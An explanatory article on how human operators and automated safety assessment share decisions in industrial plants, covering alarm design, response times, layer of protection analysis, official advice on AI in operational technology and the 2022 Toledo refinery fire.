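# Keeping operators in the loop in real-time safety assessment of automated industrial systems

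## What real-time safety assessment is and what people do in it

Real-time safety assessment uses live plant data to continuously estimate how close a running system is to harming people or the environment. Some authors call it online safety assessment. Engineers have developed it for systems such as chemical plants, power grids, nuclear stations and deep-sea submersibles. The estimate may come from rules written by experts or from a model fitted to past data. Its main use is to warn the operator, the person in the control room who supervises the plant and can intervene. A system has a human in the loop when a person's judgment or action is part of how it reaches or carries out a decision.

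A small upset illustrates how these parts work. The plant, alarm and time limit come from a simulator in *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries*, a study that built a software model of a control room operator. The fault, intermediate timings and safety estimate are fictional. In the simulator, ethene and water react in a stirred tank, and a distillation column separates the product. The operator has two minutes from the start of a disturbance to bring the process under control before an emergency shutdown begins automatically.

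A cooling valve sticks half shut and the reactor begins to warm. For the first twenty seconds every reading stays within its normal range, so no alarm sounds. But the assessment model combines temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and the combination resembles past episodes that ended badly. At twenty seconds the model's output drops from "high safety" to "medium safety" and a warning appears on the screen. The operator glances at it, finds nothing else wrong and carries on.

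At forty seconds the temperature crosses its alarm limit. An alarm beeps, and the variable's label turns from black to red. The operator opens the trend panel, which plots readings over time, and spends fifteen seconds ruling out a faulty thermometer, which would not explain both the rise in temperature and the fall in coolant flow. With about a minute left, the operator moves an on-screen slider to open the cooling valve, waits, gets no response, and cuts the ethene feed instead. The temperature levels off but does not come down in time, and the automatic shutdown stops the process at two minutes.

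Nobody is harmed, but the plant loses some production. Afterward, someone has to judge whether "medium" was the right reading at twenty seconds, because the model will learn from the answer. Someone also has to explain the shutdown, including why a correct warning was on the screen for twenty seconds without any response.

### From sensor readings to a safety level

No instrument measures safety directly. In *An Overview of Safety Analysis for Complex Engineering Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare assessing safety to diagnosing a fever, which a doctor infers from body temperature and other signs. The signs they list for chemical plants include reactor temperature and pressure, toxic gas concentrations, pump bearing vibration, the corrosion rate inside heat exchangers and operators' logs.

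He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Safety Assessment Techniques of Dynamic Systems*, describe three steps from such signs to an estimate. Engineers choose the variables that bear on safety. They build a model that maps readings of those variables to a safety state. Then they keep correcting the model as the plant changes and as feedback on its output comes in. In their notation the estimate at time t is

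Ŝ(t) = Φ(M(t); θ(t))

where M(t) is the set of measurements at that moment, Φ is the model, and θ(t) stands for the model's adjustable settings. The settings depend on time for a practical reason. In a stable plant engineers can fix them before operation begins, but machines wear and raw materials vary, and the relation between the data and safety then shifts (concept drift), which makes a model with fixed settings less accurate.

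The output Ŝ is either a class from a short list, such as low, medium and high, or a number between 0 and 1. A number can show a gradual decline in safety before the estimate crosses a class boundary, but a class is easier to tie to an instruction.

Researchers do not fully agree on which harms count. *Real-time Safety Assessment of Dynamic Systems in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Hu and He, 2023) defines the safety level by the potential damage to surrounding people and the environment, while He and colleagues add property. The choice affects the labels. For example, an event that would wreck a compressor in an empty hall lowers the safety level if property counts, but may not otherwise.

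Safety also differs from reliability. He and colleagues give the example of a drone that arrives on time along its planned route over a crowded city. The drone is reliable, but its safety is low because of what would happen if it fell. For the same reason, they separate safety assessment from fault diagnosis, which detects and locates defects inside the machine. Their chart of threats to a crewed submersible sorts events into low, medium and high safety, with separate entries for slight damage to a propeller blade, moderate damage and loss of the blade. It also includes events that are not faults in the machine, such as a sudden drop in water temperature or a pilot error.

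Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Review of Safety Studies in Process Industrial Systems*, take the stricter view that an unreliable system must also be unsafe. The submersible chart is a good reason to doubt this. If every defect counted as a danger, the estimate would fall whenever a minor part failed, and operators would soon have grounds to ignore it.

People assessed plant safety long before real-time methods existed, mostly on paper and before start-up. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a group of experts works through the design using a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "none". They apply these words to each part of the process to identify possible deviations, then ask what could cause each one and what would follow. The resulting list covers hazards and their causes for the plant as designed, but doesn't show operators its current condition,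 such as whether a cooling valve is sticking.

Later methods closed part of this gap by revising the risk figures during the plant's life. According to He and colleagues, one family of these methods uses counts of accidents and near misses from similar plants, so its figures change only after something has gone wrong, and they describe the group better than the individual plant. Real-time assessment uses the plant's own sensors. It needs more computing power than the classical methods and has less theory behind it. In He and colleagues' comparison, it applies mainly to components, whereas the classical methods apply to whole systems. An operator who supervises an entire plant may therefore have an estimate for one unit but not for the one next to it.

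There are two ways to feed data to the model. What Liu and colleagues call instance-level assessment evaluates each sample as it arrives. It suits processes that change quickly, and they report that it usually gives better results but needs more computing and more expert labels. Chunk-level assessment collects samples into batches and uses statistics of the whole batch, which is more practical when sensors deliver data at a very high rate. However, collecting a batch delays the estimate. In the two-minute plant, a model that waits for thirty seconds of data before each estimate can use up a quarter of the operator's time.

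*Safety assessment for dynamic systems* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes data-driven online assessment as being at an early stage and lists human-in-the-loop first among the open challenges. The journal accepted that survey in 2023, three years before publishing it, but a 2025 review by He and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

### The equipment around the estimate

An assessment model joins a plant that already has several layers of equipment. The control system takes in signals from the process and the operator, and adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep the process running as intended. In the upset above, the operator sends it signals through the slider on the screen. The alarm system uses sound and colour to alert the operator to conditions that need a timely response. A typical alarm depends on one variable and one limit. The fictional model used several variables at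 once, so it could warn twenty seconds earlier. Alarms can also arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

The safety instrumented system is separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a set limit is crossed. Zhang and colleagues, following the international standard IEC 61511, describe its parts as sensors that take measurements, a logic solver that determines whether to act, and final elements, such as valves, that carry out the action. The standard assigns each of the system's functions one of four safety integrity levels, according to how dependably the function must work. The ordinary control system performs none of these graded functions, so even a fast, well-tuned control loop does not count as a substitute.

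Operators work with all this equipment from the control room, mostly through screens. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant and had 47 participants deal with upsets in the process. Their software detected a deviation and then gave the operator a procedure with values suited to the current state of the process, which the operator carried out. They also propose a version that could take over control and ask the operator to approve an automatic recovery. The same estimate of the plant's state can thus be used to warn the operator, recommend an action or take one automatically, and the operator's job is different in each case.

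### What people do

People supply the judgments that models learn from, either by writing rules that turn sensor readings into a safety level or by looking at the data and naming the level themselves. Sensors produce readings far faster than experts can label them, and a late or wrong label can mislead the model's next update. *PB-OEL* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the experts' work by having a model predict one of M safety levels, which an expert usually only confirms or rejects. The expert gives the exact level only for a small share of clear cases. Confirming or rejecting a prediction is easier than naming the level, but it gives the model less information. If the expert rejects "medium" on a three-level scale, the model cannot tell whether the true level was "low" or "high".

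The person who labels data may be an engineer reviewing it in an office, but the operator has to decide whether to believe the estimate behind a live warning while the condition is still developing. Every second spent checking a warning leaves less time to act on it. The fictional operator sensibly spent fifteen seconds checking the thermometer, but had already lost twenty by dismissing the first warning.

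Operators also carry out recommended steps, override automatic ones, and take manual control when the automation fails. This is hard during live operation because they are asked to step in without notice, often when the plant is in a state they have rarely handled.

Finally, people are accountable for the result. After an accident or a costly shutdown, the plant's owner, a regulator or a court will ask who decided what. An operator may then have to spend weeks justifying a choice made in ten seconds, based on an estimate that nobody in the room could have recomputed.

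### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why these jobs are hard, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), predates all the models above. It describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove as much of the operator's work as they can by automating whatever they know how to, which tends to be the easy and predictable part. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that no designer found a way to automate.

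The operator's two main remaining tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with few actions and little overshoot. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may make the process oscillate and then struggle to tell whether the fault or the correction is the cause. Something has usually gone wrong by the time manual control is necessary, so Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

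Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails. The control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control.

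If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". Where an operator must follow the details, she recommends that the computer decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. This is harder with models learned from data, which often contain no sequence of reasons to trace.

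The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its support is anecdotal, such as an account of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Its evidence on whether automation helps is mixed. In one study it cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, while in a complex cockpit simulator performance was better with the autopilot. So the paper does not show that less automation would be safer, but it gives a strong reason to doubt that automation reduces the need for skilled people. It also concludes that the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely have to step in, may need the greatest spending on training.

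Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the plant, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Bainbridge used an older term, working storage, for something close to it. An operator in active control mostly keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions, in a form useful for the next ones, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

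An operator called away from other work by a warning does not have that half hour, and Bainbridge links the choice between manual and automatic shutdown to the time available. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that take only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, the company should not build the plant. For failures between these extremes, a manual response can give the operator more time, provided that operators practise it often on a realistic simulator. A plant that allows two minutes falls in this middle range, because its operator has time for a practised response but very little for working out an unfamiliar fault.

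## Dividing decisions between the operator and the machine

Bainbridge's advice on shutdowns gives the whole response either to the operator or to an automatic system, but designers can also split it between the two. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer sets the degree of automation separately for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

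A fictional reactor illustrates the choices. A pump circulates cooling water around the vessel. If the pump stops, the reaction heats the contents until the pressure bursts the vessel, unless the operator or the machine closes the feed valve in time.

| Function | Mostly the operator | Shared | Mostly the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reads gauges on a walk round the plant | Chooses which sensor readings to display | Software collects all readings and highlights unusual ones |
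| Analysis | Works out from the trends that cooling has failed | Uses a software forecast of the temperature | A model estimates the safety level and names the pump as the likely cause |
| Decision | Chooses what to do | Considers a recommendation to cut the feed | Software selects cutting the feed |
| Action | Closes the valve by hand | Clicks a button that closes the valve | The control system closes the valve unprompted |

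A company can pick a different column in each row. For example, Abbas and colleagues' decision aid automated sensing and analysis but left the action to the operator.

Parasuraman and colleagues use a finer scale of ten levels for decisions. At the lowest level, the operator gets no help. At the next three, the computer lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At the fifth level it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. Above that it acts first and informs the operator afterward, and at the top it acts without involving anyone.

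Under this framework, designers judge a proposed setting first by its effect on the operator, including workload, situation awareness, over-reliance and loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision. The framework guides discussion but doesn't dictate an answer, so two competent teams could choose different settings for the same reactor. The line between analysis and decision also blurs in practice. For example, a screen that reads "pump failure: cut feed" presents both at once. For fast hazards, the choice is narrower because there is too little time for many of the options.

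### Whether the operator has time

The process safety time is the time between a fault and the hazardous event without intervention. Suppose it is 12 minutes for the reactor. After the pump stops, the temperature takes one minute to reach the alarm limit. The operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, five to diagnose the problem and two to close the feed valve. The reactor then takes another four minutes to stop heating up. The total is 13 minutes, so the operator cannot be the safeguard against this hazard.

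Automating one of the four functions could save the missing minute. If a single click closes the valve, the action takes seconds instead of two minutes, and the total falls to about 11 minutes. That passes the test, but one interrupted diagnosis would use up the margin.

Process safety consultants ask for a wider margin than this. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) use a "maximum allowable response time" in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (an IPL is an independent protection layer). It runs from the moment a measurement reaches the alarm setting to the point of no return, after which no correction can prevent the accident. In the reactor that point comes eight minutes after the pump stops, which leaves seven minutes from the alarm for a response that takes eight. The consultants usually want the allowable time to be no more than half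 the process safety time, or six minutes here. They also want it to exceed five minutes for a response made entirely in the control room, and ten if someone has to go out into the plant. The two-minute plant described earlier fails this test, so its operator can save production but should not count as a safeguard against an accident.

Diagnosis is the hardest step to estimate, so Bridges and colleagues allow a fixed five minutes for an unmistakable alarm in a simple process and ten for a complex unit. Both values assume that the operator has a troubleshooting guide. The ten-minute figure comes from research on nuclear control rooms, which suggested a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within ten minutes and 99% within forty. With ten minutes for diagnosis, the reactor response would take 18 minutes.

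If an assessment model gave a warning five minutes before the ordinary alarm, a response that included five minutes of diagnosis would finish eight minutes after the pump stopped, with four minutes to spare. But the ordinary alarm sounds only one minute after the pump stops, so the model would have to give its warning four minutes before the failure, by detecting an early sign such as rising vibration in the pump's bearings. A model that only detected the temperature rise sooner could save at most one minute, leaving no margin. If the unit is complex enough to need ten minutes of diagnosis, even the five-minute gain is too small.

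The warning also has to be accurate. Suppose the model catches eight out of ten pump failures and the operator deals successfully with nine out of ten of its warnings. In the two cases the model misses, the operator has only the ordinary alarm and finishes a minute too late. The response then fails in 28% of pump failures (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). False warnings cause harm more slowly. If the pump fails once in ten years and the model gives one false warning a month, the operator sees about 120 false warnings for every real failure. An operator with that experience would reasonably spend longer checking the next warning, and the time test leaves no spare minutes for that.

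### Counting the operator as a safeguard

An operator needs enough time to respond, but a company also has to know how much protection the response provides. The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Engineers estimate how often an initiating event occurs, multiply that by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed, and compare the resulting accident frequency with a target. Crediting an operator's response means including its probability of failure in this multiplication.

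Take a larger version of the reactor, in which a loss of cooling needs an hour to become dangerous. The pump fails 0.1 times a year, the operator fails to respond correctly on one occasion in ten, and a relief valve fails to release the pressure on one occasion in a hundred:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

Credit for the operator lowers the calculated accident frequency from one in 1,000 years to one in 10,000 years. Without that credit, a company with a target of one in 10,000 years would have to buy another safeguard, so it has a financial reason to claim the credit.

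The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) checks this. A layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. It must also be effective without help from another safeguard, which for an operator means completing the whole "detect – think – do" sequence. The company must have documents that prove both independence and effectiveness. HSE refuses credit if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, acts through a valve that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time. Few control-room operators would be free of other demands during an alarm flood like the one before the 2022 refinery fire near Toledo, Ohio.

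Independence is particularly hard to show where one person does several jobs. Chambers gives the example of Buncefield, a British fuel depot that exploded in 2005 after a tank overflowed. In the depot work he describes, operators calculated the space in a tank, lined up the pipes, watched the filling and stopped it. They also checked levels and responded to the alarms meant to catch mistakes in that work. After the accident, operators kept these tasks, but an electromechanical system became the final layer of protection.

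*Integrate people into process safety* (R. M. Modi, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) gives a framework for operator actions in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. An "action" is a planned activity, such as adjusting a valve according to a procedure, and an "intervention" is a corrective step taken after an alarm or a deviation. In the analysis, what the operator does can be an initiating event, an independent protection layer, or part of a safety instrumented function (a protective task of a safety instrumented system). On the reactor, closing the wrong cooling valve is an initiating event, answering the temperature alarm is a protection layer, and pressing a button wired into the shutdown system is part of a safety instrumented function.

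The same person should not fill the first two roles in one accident scenario. Bridges and colleagues explain that whatever caused the first error, such as fatigue, distraction or a faulty instruction, may still be present when the alarm sounds. Similarly, if an operator starts an upset by following a decision aid's wrong recommendation, the company cannot count on that operator to correct it while still looking at the same recommendation.

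### How much credit an operator can earn

The credit is usually limited to a factor of ten, which assumes that the operator fails at least one time in ten. Bridges and colleagues apply this limit in line with 2015 guidelines from an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). IEC 61511 sets a matching limit for the basic process control system, which normally displays the alarms. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis quotes the clause in a 2025 podcast: the risk reduction claimed for a protection layer in that system "shall be less than or equal to 10".

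Companies can claim a greater risk reduction from an operator's response to an alarm, but this requires much more engineering. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, an alarm and response that reduce risk by more than a factor of ten count as a safety instrumented system, and the company has to manage them as one. HSE's *Control systems* gives one failure in ten as typical for a well-designed system and one in a hundred as the best achievable with exceptional care. For a higher claim, the supporting software must meet the same integrity requirement, which would include any model whose warning the operator depends on. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allowed a factor of 100.

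Even the ordinary factor of ten is harder to achieve than it looks, because it depends on the equipment as well as the operator. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, points out that the instrument must work, the alarm must sound and not be disabled or suppressed, and the operator must know what to do and do it. If the instrument and the alarm each work 97% of the time and the operator responds correctly 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 89% of the time, just short of the 90% that a factor of ten requires.

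The best evidence for a particular plant is a drill. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills on 12 alarm responses at three companies' sites in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator passed, with average times of 2.2 to 7 minutes against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. The 98 successes are good evidence for a failure rate below one in ten. But some responses had only five drills, and an operator who fails one time in five could easily pass five in a row. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm, because the card told them about it.

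Where drills are lacking, the consultants estimate the failure probability from a baseline of 0.0008 and a set of multipliers. One multiplier depends on n, the number of times a year that an operator practises the response or performs it for real:

(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²

At one practice a year this comes to about 27, which gives a failure probability of 0.022 if all other conditions are normal. A 12-hour shift multiplies that by five, to 0.11, and the operator no longer qualifies for any credit. Practising twice a year lowers it to about 0.07. The formula is the consultancy's own and its precision is doubtful, but it shows how easily ordinary working conditions can eliminate the credit.

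Suppose the company adds an assessment model to the slower reactor, and the model gives the operator an extra warning. The warning has no effect until the operator acts on it, so the company would be wrong to count it as another layer that fails one time in ten and report 0.00001 accidents a year. The warning covers only the "detect" part of the sequence, and Chambers notes that this mistake is common in claims for operators. If the operator is ill, busy or wrong about the remedy, neither the alarm nor the warning helps.

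Suppose the operator's 0.1 probability of failure consists of 0.06 for noticing alarms too late and 0.04 for responding wrongly. A perfect warning could remove the 0.06 but would leave the 0.04, whereas using the extra factor would put the combined failure probability at 0.01. The usual limit also prevents the company from claiming 0.04, so the accident frequency stays at 0.0001. The warning may still be worth buying because it makes the assumed 0.1 easier to achieve.

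A model that closed the feed valve itself would not depend on the operator, but it could still share equipment with other layers. Marszal explains that IEC 61511 allows at most two items in one accident scenario to go through the basic process control system. His example is a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. A failed control loop is the first item, the alarm is the second, and an automatic cut in fuel is the third. Running an assessment model on the same system would add a fourth item.

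### Official advice on letting AI decide

Government agencies have also advised companies on how far AI should control equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber agency, with partners from five other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

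The agencies' firmest warning is that large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments, because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies expect companies to use language models mainly in business systems, on data exported from the plant, and predictive models closer to the equipment. The warning is therefore not aimed mainly at a model that estimates a reactor's safety from its sensors, but the agencies' broader concern that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently does apply to such a model.

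A more capable language model might fabricate less, but that alone would not make it a protection layer. It would still need a measured failure rate, independence from the other layers and a way to be tested regularly.

CISA and its partners advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and computing delays. They also warn that when AI acts directly on the controls, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention, but they give no minimum time for the person to respond. On the 12-minute reactor, a person who steps in at the ninth minute satisfies the wording of the advice but cannot prevent the accident. The agencies wrote the advice mainly for machine learning, language models and AI agents, and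 they treat fixed-logic automation, including some safety instrumented systems, as a separate category, so the advice is not an argument against conventional automatic shutdown.

The agencies also want a fallback for every process that uses AI. The company should be able to return the process to conventional automation or manual control, and should set the performance and safety thresholds at which it will do so. Its safety procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. If the fallback is manual control, the time test applies again from the handover, and the operator needs skills that automation may have weakened.

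The US National Security Agency, which helped write the advice, lists fail-safe mechanisms and human involvement in critical decisions among the main measures (NSA, 2025). The advice is voluntary, so any legal duty of oversight has to come from elsewhere. The agencies give no failure rates to support their limits, so a company still has to do its own analysis for each hazard.

### Approval, veto and automatic action

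Approval and veto both keep a person in the decision, but they have opposite results when the person does nothing. If the reactor's software waits for approval and the operator is absent or overloaded, the feed valve stays open and the vessel keeps heating, which at worst causes an accident. If the software acts unless vetoed, it closes the valve even when the operator doesn't respond, which at worst causes a needless shutdown.

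Letting the software act unless the operator vetoes it suits hazards where waiting is dangerous and the action does little harm. Requiring the operator's approval first makes more sense where the action could itself cause damage and the plant can safely wait for an answer. Designers can also let the software act on clear cases and refer only the uncertain ones to the operator.

The process safety time limits how long the operator has to veto the software's decision. On the 12-minute reactor, the software detects the fault after one minute and the valve must close by the eighth, so the operator has at most seven minutes to object. A careful designer might allow only three, which is too short for the five-minute diagnosis, and an operator who vetoes halfway through the diagnosis is close to guessing. The display should therefore show something the operator can check quickly, such as whether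 the cooling flow has fallen as the temperature has risen.

A veto also adds a new way to fail, because the operator can cancel an action that the plant needed. One solution is to let operators veto only an early, mild action and not the final shutdown. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal describes a fired heater with an early automatic action of this kind. If liquid stops flowing through the heater's tubes, they can overheat and burst. A full shutdown puts out the flame, and staff must then purge the firebox and relight it. Many companies instead have the control system turn the fuel down to a small flame that will not damage the tubes. They can delay the full shutdown because the tubes often survive for many minutes and sometimes for hours or days. An operator could be allowed to veto the fuel reduction while the delayed shutdown stayed automatic.

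### Automatic shutdown or human discretion

Speed and reliability favour automatic shutdown. It needs no diagnosis, works the same way at any hour, and at the second of the four safety integrity levels fails no more than once in a hundred demands. An operator is usually assumed to fail once in ten.

One argument for giving operators discretion is that they can prevent needless shutdowns, often called spurious trips. After such a shutdown on Marszal's heater, the purge and relighting can spoil the product or force the company to restart a reactor or a distillation column. Bridges and colleagues regard human response as a valuable safeguard partly because a person can recognise a false alarm and keep the plant running.

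Suppose that in the slower reactor a faulty sensor falsely indicates a loss of cooling once every two years, while real losses still occur once in ten. An automatic shutdown that fails one time in a hundred would stop the plant needlessly ten times in 20 years, and the relief valve would be needed for a real loss of cooling once in 1,000 years. If an operator made the decision instead, and was right nine times out of ten about both real and false alarms, there would be only one needless shutdown in 20 years. But the relief valve, which is the last safeguard, would be needed ten times as often, or once in 100 years.

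Better equipment can make the choice less stark. In a sample hazard study that Bridges and colleagues reproduce, an automatic system closes a storage tank's inlet valve only if two level sensors agree that the level is too high. This keeps one false high reading from stopping the plant, but it also means that one sensor stuck at a low reading can prevent a needed shutdown.

Faults that no designer foresaw are a stronger reason to keep people involved. An automatic shutdown responds to the conditions its designers listed. An operator may notice an odd noise reported from the plant floor, or two readings that make no sense together, and stop the process before anyone can name the fault. A model trained on past episodes has little relevant data for such a case. But Bridges and colleagues exclude from layer of protection analysis any response that requires diagnosing a novel fault, so a company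 can't count this ability toward its target. The exclusion is reasonable because nobody can drill a response to an unknown fault or estimate how long it will take.

Operators are valuable in unforeseen situations, but that does not make foreseen ones less dangerous. The 12-minute reactor needs an automatic shutdown for loss of cooling, whatever else its operator can do. The operator should be able to trigger that shutdown early, on suspicion alone, but not block it.

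## Setting alarms that an operator can act on

Operators usually look into a problem because an alarm or a warning from an assessment model prompts them to, and they seldom intervene on suspicion alone. How well these alarms and warnings work depends on how many of them are true and how many arrive at once.

### Why most warnings of rare danger are false

A warning from the model is a hit if the plant is unsafe in that minute and a false alarm if it is safe. Silence in an unsafe minute is a miss. Engineers usually describe a model by its detection rate, the share of unsafe minutes in which it warns, and its false alarm rate, the share of safe minutes in which it warns. An operator who sees a warning needs a different figure, the probability that the plant is unsafe.

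Suppose that a plant is unsafe for 10 minutes a year, and that a model has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A year has 525,600 minutes, which divide up as follows:

| | Model warns | Model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsafe minutes | 9.5 hits | 0.5 misses |
| 525,590 safe minutes | About 526 false alarms | About 525,064 correct silences |

The operator sees about 535 warnings a year, and under 2% of them are true. In general, if there are u unsafe and s safe minutes, and the model has detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the share of warnings that are true is

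d × u / (d × u + f × s)

Here s is more than 50,000 times as large as u, so even a tiny f produces far more false alarms than hits. Overall accuracy is useless for judging this, because a model that never warned would be right in 99.998% of all minutes, compared with 99.9% for this model.

False alarms would have to fall to 9.5 a year, or roughly one every 38 days, for half the warnings to be true. That requires a false alarm rate of about 0.002%, some 55 times lower than before.

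Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the model issues a warning, but the model will also detect fewer real dangers. Suppose, for example, that the model gives each minute a danger score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe minutes follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until half the warnings are true would cut the detection rate from 95% to about 70%.

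Another option is to require two warnings in a row. If false alarms occurred independently, two would fall in consecutive minutes only about once every two years. In practice they cluster, because a drifting sensor can distort the model's output for hours, so the gain is smaller. Every true warning would also come a minute later, and on the 12-minute reactor one minute determined whether the operator could prevent the accident.

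A model may still be acceptable when only a low share of its warnings are true. If the operator can dismiss a false warning in a minute, 526 of them take about nine hours a year, which is little time to spend on catching a developing explosion. If each needs a five-minute diagnosis, the total rises to 44 hours. A plant with 50 such models would produce about three false warnings an hour. False alarms also erode operators' trust.

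### How many alarms an operator can handle

Three documents are widely used for guidance on alarm rates. ISA-18.2 is the American standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), and its current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it into an international standard, IEC 62682. The second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers average rates, peak rates and floods at each operator's console, with only minor technical changes from the first. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that own and operate industrial equipment, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). In Britain, HSE lists an earlier European edition of the IEC standard as relevant good practice.

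The usual threshold for an alarm flood is 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. The threshold is lenient, since it leaves the operator only one minute per alarm, whereas Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes to diagnose a single unmistakable alarm.

EEMUA 191 has separate guidance for the period after a major upset. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, quotes figures from before the current edition. Under those figures, 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes is "hard to cope with", and more than 100 is excessive and very likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system. The fourth edition still treats the long-term average and the aftermath of an upset separately.

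A monthly average can hide a dangerous alarm flood. One percent of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a plant can meet the 1% target even if all of the month's floods fall in one seven-hour upset that a single operator has to deal with in one shift. The percentage also gives a period with 11 alarms the same weight as one with 200. ISA-18.2 recommends analysing the number of floods and each one's duration, alarm count and peak rate, but it sets no targets for these measures.

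### The Toledo refinery fire

On September 20, 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. CSB traces the accident to an upset the evening before. Water built up in a drum that collected naphtha, a light flammable liquid, from the top of a crude oil distillation tower, then overflowed into other equipment, where the pressure rose. By morning a relief valve was opening and closing so violently that the vibration broke a small pipe. The leaking naphtha did not ignite, but staff had to make an emergency shutdown of the unit that normally processed naphtha.

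The crude tower kept running, with only one place left to send its naphtha. During the day shift, its pressure exceeded the opening pressure of its relief valves 11 times. In the afternoon, managers and engineers met to discuss shutting the tower down or recirculating its oil, and decided against both. The CSB found no evidence that the night shift received any guidance from the meeting.

At 4:56 p.m. a night-shift operator began cutting the tower's supply of light crude to zero, which caused another upset, and the naphtha drum filled within minutes. At 5:41 the operators opened a valve to send the excess to a gas plant that was out of use. They did not know that the day shift had closed the bottom outlet of the gas plant's tower. That tower's two high-level alarms sounded at 5:53, and at 6:06 an operator shelved them, temporarily removing them from the active alarm screen. Three minutes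 later, naphtha overflowed through a bypass pipe into the fuel gas drum, which supplied the refinery's furnaces and normally held only gas.

The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The operators took at least six minutes to ask field workers to check the drum, and 55 alarms sounded between 6:10 and 6:17. The field workers started draining the drum, apparently believing that it held a water-based solution. The two brothers also released liquid directly to the ground. At 6:39 a nearby gas detector measured vapour concentrated enough to burn, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The vapour ignited at 6:46. An operator finally realised where the naphtha was coming from at 7:04 and closed the valve.

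In the 12 hours before the fire, the system recorded 3,712 alarms. On the night shift, the rate ranged from 24 to 281 alarms per 10 minutes. In the last 75 minutes, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. This alarm pointed to the source of the naphtha, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

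The gas plant tower's alarms sounded 16 minutes before it overflowed, and the operators could have stopped the flow by closing one valve from the control room. In principle that was enough time, even with ten minutes for diagnosis, so lack of time does not fully explain what they missed. Because they were filling the tower on purpose, a high level was probably not news to them, and they had dozens of other alarms to attend to.

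The CSB concludes that the flood of alarms contributed to the accident by distracting the operators and delaying their responses. It also blames weak safeguards, the decision to keep running, and missing procedures. For example, the refinery had no written instructions for dealing with a high level in the fuel gas drum. The case therefore does not prove that fewer alarms alone would have saved the two workers.

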